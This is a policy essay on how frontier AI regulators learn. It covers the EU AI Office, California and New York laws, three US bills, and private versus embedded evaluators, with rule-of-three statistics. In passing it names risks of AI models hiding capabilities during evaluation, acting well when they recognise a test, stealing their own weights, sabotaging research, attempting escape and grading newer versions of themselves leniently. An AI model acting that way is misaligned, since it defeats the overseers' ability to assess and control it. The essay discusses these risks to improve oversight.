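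The model report is the closest thing to a submission that any frontier regulator receives. In it, the company has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, describe the evaluations it ran, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Requiring samples is good because they let a reviewer notice misleading scores. For example, if a company reports that its model failed 95% of hacking tasks, the samples might show that the model kept running out of time.

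The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). It can now demand documents, test a model itself, require changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than CAISI's or the UK institute's. The office has more than 125 staff, but far fewer can judge a model evaluation because the staff include lawyers, economists and policy specialists. It can hire outside experts for testing, but it may lose what they learn when they leave.

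The code also contains something like the FDA's predicate. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full process, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for it. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score at most negligibly higher on relevant capability tests. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the older model, which it normally has only for its own models.

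So a past case can guide the evaluation of the same company's next model, but usually not a competitor's. The shortcut will also rarely help with the models that matter most, since a new frontier model is usually more capable than the last one. That restriction makes sense, because even an accurate safety report on a weaker model provides little evidence of what a stronger one can do.

Companies that sign the code agree to publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so competitors may get to read those. The full reports stay with the AI Office, which could publish anonymized examples of good and bad evidence, as Singapore's bank supervisor did with AI practices at banks.

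### Filings in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Every three months, they normally send the office a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover.

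New York's RAISE Act has similar publication requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither state requires an outside evaluation. Developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Lawmakers in both states considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires them.

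A new developer can read all its competitors' published frameworks and model reports, but it can't tell whether a regulator found their evidence adequate, because neither state approves models before release. If it copies the most common practice, it may be copying something weak that nobody has checked.

Regulators could learn more from the incident reports, because these describe what went wrong. California's emergency office has long experience with earthquakes and wildfires but little with AI. New York's office will at least have the financial regulator's bank examiners as colleagues. But RAISE gives it only documents to review, without models to test, and it will need its own technical staff to answer questions such as whether a model hid its abilities during an evaluation.

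Both states plan yearly public reports. California will combine and anonymize its incident data, but there are so few large developers that it may have to leave out a lot to keep readers from guessing which company was involved. One anonymous example that explained why an incident was or wasn't serious enough to report would help a developer decide whether to report a near miss, which a count of incidents wouldn't do.

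## What the record implies for proposed frontier AI regulators

Members of Congress want to give a federal agency the power to block dangerous frontier models, which would move AI closer to the approval regulation that drugs face. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell examined whether approval regulation could work for frontier AI, starting with the conditions that make it work for drugs.

### What drugs have that frontier models lack

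The FDA knows what it is regulating, because a drug is usually one identifiable molecule from the first trial to the pharmacy. It also knows who is developing drugs, because a company must register a drug with the agency before testing it in people. Reviewers know most of the harms to look for. For example, many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have established ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability. Finally, unapproved drugs are hard to sell on a large scale, because insurers pay only for listed products from licensed providers.

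Carpenter and Ezell identify four areas where frontier AI fits badly:

- The product is hard to define. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or run a thousand copies as a team, and it isn't obvious when the result counts as a new model.
- Nobody can put a sensible probability on some of the harms, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.
- The risks may spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but a thief can copy a stolen model and pass it on.
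- Several companies may share the work. If one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product, the company that files the submission may not control what happens later.

Frontier AI does better on another condition, the number of companies to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works partly because a regulator can keep track of a limited number of companies, though they say nobody has proved this. There are only about five frontier developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

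Carpenter and Ezell argue that governments could overcome some of the problems by experimenting with policy, learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. The history of drug regulation supports this argument. The FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology, and work at the National Cancer Institute was critical to the agency's idea of testing drugs in phases. So a regulator can borrow good methods from scientists who have no approval power.

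But the same paper gives a reason to doubt that a regulator will learn enough under lighter rules. Because a drug company needs the FDA's approval, it follows the FDA's instructions for a trial and runs more tests than it otherwise would. A regulator without a veto will probably see fewer tests, designed more to suit the company.

Carpenter and Ezell also recognize that waiting to learn may be unsafe if the worst harm comes early. A new drug stays off the market while the FDA waits for more evidence about it, but AI models stay on the market while Congress waits for more evidence about how to regulate them.

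### How little a clean record proves

A regulator might hope that experience will settle the question. If it reviews enough models and nothing goes wrong, the risk must be low. To see how many is enough, suppose that every case has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failure in n cases is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

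p ≈ 3/n

If a regulator has seen no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 500 cases, roughly the number of AI submissions behind the FDA's draft guidance on drugs, the bound would be 0.6%. With none in 40, about the number of evaluations CAISSI had completed by May, it would be 7.5%. Neither agency claims to have had no failures. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a regulator would need 3,000 cases without a failure, which would take 200 years if five developers each released three models a year.

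The uncertainty is greater still because frontier models aren't independent. Models from one developer share data, training methods and staff, so they may share a fault. In the extreme case where all of a developer's models fail or none do, 40 evaluations of models from five developers provide only as much evidence as five independent cases. The upper bound is then 45%, calculated with the exact formula because the shortcut is too rough for so few cases.

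The models are also not comparable to one another. If 40 models lacked the skill to break into a power grid, their clean record is almost no evidence about a 41st model that has it. Reviewers can also miss failures, for instance when a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, or when a customer misuses a model and nobody traces the harm back to it. If reviewers notice only one failure in four, the upper bound on the failure rate after 40 clean cases rises from 7.5% to about 30%.

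A regulator can learn faster by counting test attacks and near misses rather than releases. Testers can attack a single model's safeguards 3,000 times, and if every attack fails, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.1%, though a new kind of attack may still work the first time. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so a regulator that reads 30 good accounts of them a year can learn what goes wrong without waiting for a catastrophe. This is a strong argument for compulsory incident reports, even if Congress never requires approval.

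### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
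|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Revised in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and the Commerce secretary can block a model |

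A verifier, or "independent verification organization", is a private body that checks developers for the regulator. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act shows most clearly what a company would have to submit. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and Obernolte has not signed on to the revision. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a large developer to publish a safety framework, review it every year and hire an outside auditor to check that the company follows it. Developers would also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, according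 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). They could redact trade secrets and security details. The Commerce Department would receive reports of critical safety incidents and of catastrophic risks, including risks from models that large developers use internally. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

The largest developers (more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) would also need a verifier to assess their framework, governance, monitoring and handling of known risks. This assessment is closer to a bank examiner's review of risk management than to an FDA reviewer's review of one product.

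The verifier's standard would be harder to apply than anything bank examiners use. A developer's precautions must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model offers $20 billion in benefits and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the probability of the disaster is below 2%. By the rule of three, a verifier would need 150 comparable cases without a disaster to show that from experience, and no verifier will have that many. It would have to rely on tests and judgment, and two careful verifiers could easily disagree.

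Another flaw in the July text was that the regulator could raise, but not lower, the threshold of 10^26 computing operations used to define a frontier model. The bill required the regulator to consider improvements in algorithms, but such improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

The next developer could read its competitors' frameworks and model reports, as in California, but it would also need to know why a verifier accepted them. A short public summary of each assessment, like the FDA's device summaries, would provide those reasons with little extra work.

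Employees could also provide information, but the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. This omission is serious because verifiers and file reviewers see mainly what the company chooses to show them.

### An office with 180 days to write its rules

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan circulated as a draft in June. Seven weeks later, they introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises that speed. The June draft would have established what is now CAISSI in law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section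 by Section*.

Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the July bill for omitting the $100 million a year included in the earlier draft. The bill still gave a new office 180 days to write its rules.

The workload makes the criticism more persuasive. Within the same 180 days, a new under secretary of commerce would have to write three sets of binding regulations, covering the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes count as modifying a model or framework. Each set would need to go through public comment. By comparison, the FDA's non-binding guidance on AI devices was still a draft after 21 months.

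A new office might meet the deadline by copying the frameworks companies already publish. That would turn current industry practices into federal rules before anyone in government had checked whether they work.

The criticism may well still apply to Trahan's revision. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the main changes are that federal rules become a minimum that states can exceed, and that the bill covers catastrophic risks from AI systems that improve themselves. The second change gives the office more to do, but neither this account nor the later comparison of the three bills mentions new money or a longer deadline.

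The comparison doesn't mention special hiring powers in any of the bills either. These may matter as much as the legal power to block a model. In its comments on a blueprint for federal oversight, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. A bill could let the regulator pay more than normal government salaries, hire faster and carry money over from one year to the next. It could also specify what happens when the regulator misses a review deadline. If a model goes on sale automatically after 30 days, a shortage of reviewers weakens safety. Requiring the model to wait for a decision would mean that the shortage hurts developers instead, which gives them a good reason to lobby for more reviewers.

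### Government reviewers or licensed verifiers

Private verifiers could hire specialists at market salaries and start work while a federal agency was still recruiting. They might also develop different tests, so that one verifier would catch a fault another had missed. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. He argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to write perfect, permanent rules.

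To keep verifiers honest, the July text would require them to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. They could lose their licenses if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. They could also lose their licenses if technology made their methods obsolete.

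These are sensible rules, but the threat of losing a license depends on someone noticing failures. Serious failures may be rare, and a lenient verifier could work for years before one exposed it. In a market with five large customers, losing one would cost a verifier perhaps a fifth of its income. A developer that can choose its verifier can get lenient treatment without bribery by picking the one with the least demanding tests.

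Licensing verifiers also takes considerable expertise. Under the July text, the under secretary could license a verifier only after finding every element of its plan adequate, including its benchmarks and methods. An office that has never evaluated a frontier model would struggle to make that finding. It could convene expert panels, as the bill allows, but many of the experts will have worked for developers or hope to. Once licensed, each verifier would gain experience from its own clients, while the office would read the reports. The FAA's problems with the 737 MAX show how a regulator can lose its understanding of a design when others make the findings.

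Government evaluators would see every developer's models and could run the same test on each, as the ECB's inspectors did with banks. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could also be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

The strongest argument against government evaluators is that the administration told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments. Evaluators who are independent of the companies may still answer to the president. A president might find it harder to silence private verifiers, although an administration that can revoke their licenses would also have considerable influence over them.

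Dividing the work between the government and verifiers seems better than relying on either alone. The government would test for the worst dangers itself, such as help with biological weapons, because it already has secret information about them and five customers are too few to support a good market. Verifiers would check more routine matters, such as whether a company follows its own framework and protects its models from theft. The government would repeat a random sample of the verifiers' assessments from scratch. If verifiers didn't know which ones, a lenient verifier would risk being caught long before a disaster.

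### Evaluators inside the company

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, but Schiff's own bill relies on private verifiers. California has also proposed independent monitors.

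An evaluator who works at a developer's offices can learn things that would never appear in a submission. Suppose the developer runs 12 tests for dangerous hacking skills, and the model does alarmingly well on one. The staff decide that the test was badly designed, replace it and submit 12 reassuring results. They may have been right about the test, but a reviewer who reads only the submission wouldn't know about the original result. An evaluator who was at the meeting where the staff decided to replace the test could ask them to run the original again.

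A company may use a new model for months to write code and run experiments before it sells access to anyone. If the model could steal its own weights or sabotage research, the danger would start with that internal use, so a review of files at release would come too late.

The objections are also substantial. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff come to like them, and some will want jobs there. They may start to see the company's habits as normal. Developers will worry about leaks, especially if an evaluator later joins a competitor. And what evaluators learn may stay in their heads, as much of it did in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot.

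File review is cheaper than meetings, leaves a record, and lets one person compare five companies' answers to the same question. Competitors can also read a redacted version of a file, whereas an evaluator's impressions of a meeting can't be published.

A regulator could get much of the benefit of both by moving evaluators to a different company every six months or so, barring them for a year or two from jobs at companies they had evaluated, and having all of them run a common set of tests. Evaluators would then compare companies the way bank examiners compare models. Each would write a memo when leaving a company, and the next evaluator could mark what it had left out. Evaluators who moved often would know each company less deeply, since it takes time to learn how a company works, so staggering the moves would be better than replacing a whole team at once.

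Embedding evaluators in AI companies would cost little by the industry's standards. If five companies each had eight evaluators, at $300,000 a year per evaluator including overheads, the total would be $12 million a year. That is still more than the $10 million a year CAISI gets from Congress, so the center can't deliver embedded evaluators under a bill that provides no new money.

### Rules now or after a trial period

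Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, most duties would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. According to their November article, some people think AI could be training its own more powerful successors as soon as summer 2027. That forecast may be wrong, but a law meant to control such systems shouldn't depend on it being wrong.

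The usual argument for a trial is that early rules are often bad. A regulator that has seen few cases will ask for what is easy to describe, such as a document or a benchmark score, and the requirement may remain long after it stops being useful. A rule built around the first developer's methods could also burden later developers who work differently. EASA took this risk by starting with Daedalean.

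But going without rules has drawbacks too, such as the seven-month delay that Stern found for pioneering medical devices. Frontier developers already face unwritten criteria, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. A rough published standard would have been easier for them to meet than a verbal one.

A trial is also only useful if the regulator can collect the information it needs, which the FDA couldn't do in Pre-Cert. A voluntary trial for frontier AI would have the same weakness, and the developer most worth studying might decline to take part.

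An informal trial of private verifiers may be about to start. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors all answer a few common questions and someone in government compares the answers, Congress could learn how much access the auditors got, how long they took and whether two of them reached the same conclusion about the same model, all before it licenses any verifiers. Congress will learn almost nothing from the audits if each auditor writes a confidential report to its own client.

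The states could provide another trial. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped them from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Under the revision, California could put monitors inside AI companies while New York relied on written reports. The comparison would be imperfect because the same few developers operate in both states. But if a model caused a near miss, observers could see which state's regulators heard about it first and which understood it.

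Different powers and rules can take effect on different dates. The government doesn't need to know how to write a good general standard before it uses an emergency power to stop a model, and the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce secretary that power almost immediately. Duties to report incidents and give evaluators access could start within weeks, since they produce the information that later rules need. Detailed pass marks could wait a year. The July FRONTIER text called for yearly reviews of the rules on safety frameworks. Yearly reviews are a good idea for pass marks too, particularly if each pass mark expires unless the regulator renews it with a written reason.

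An emergency power needs limits, or it could lead to more unexplained decisions like the one on Fable. Requiring the government to publish a short explanation within, say, 30 days would still let it act the same afternoon.

### Years to learn, months between models

Earlier regulators rarely worked at the pace of frontier AI. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that a developer releases a major model every four months.

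| Earlier process | Time taken | One developer's releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: filing to a decision with special controls | 3 months | 0 or 1 |
| Singapore: review of banks' AI to proposed guidelines | About 1.5 years | 4 |
| EASA: first Daedalean project to draft guidance | 1 year 9 months | 5 |
| FDA: first drug-eluting stent application to published criteria | About 6 years | 18 |
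| EASA: first Daedalean project to first proposed rules | 6 years 4 months | 19 |

Some of this time went on tasks AI can speed up, such as reading files, searching old decisions, writing test software and drafting. An evaluator inside a company might have records of 10,000 test runs in which a model tried to complete a task, too many for a small team to read carefully. Suppose an AI tool flags 300 as suspicious and the staff read those. They also read a random 300 of the other 9,700 and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged runs, or about 97, could still contain a problem. That may be acceptable for minor faults but not for signs that a model was trying to escape, so for those the staff would need to read more runs or use a second tool.

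The best AI tools for reviewing submissions will often come from the companies under review. A model may miss the same faults its developer missed, and it could conceivably be too lenient when evaluating a newer version of itself. A regulator should therefore check each developer's models with other developers' tools, and run those tools on its own computers so that no company can see what the reviewers are looking for.

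AI helps less with the slowest parts of learning. Users still need months to discover how a model fails in hospitals or banks, and the public needs time to comment on a rule. Reading faster also doesn't remove the need for someone accountable to decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers are using AI to speed up their own work too, so a regulator that becomes twice as fast may still not catch up.

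A frontier regulator would gain more by changing how it makes rules. The quickest entry in the table is the FDA's decision on IDx-DR, because the agency wrote the requirements for later devices as part of deciding the first case. Congress could let a frontier regulator do the same. When it cleared a model with new hacking skills, it would publish the tests it had relied on, and the next developer with a similar model would have to run them or something stricter. Making rules this way could take weeks instead of years. But a weak test of the first model would become the starting point for its competitors, so the regulator should put its best people on that case and set an early date for reviewing the result.
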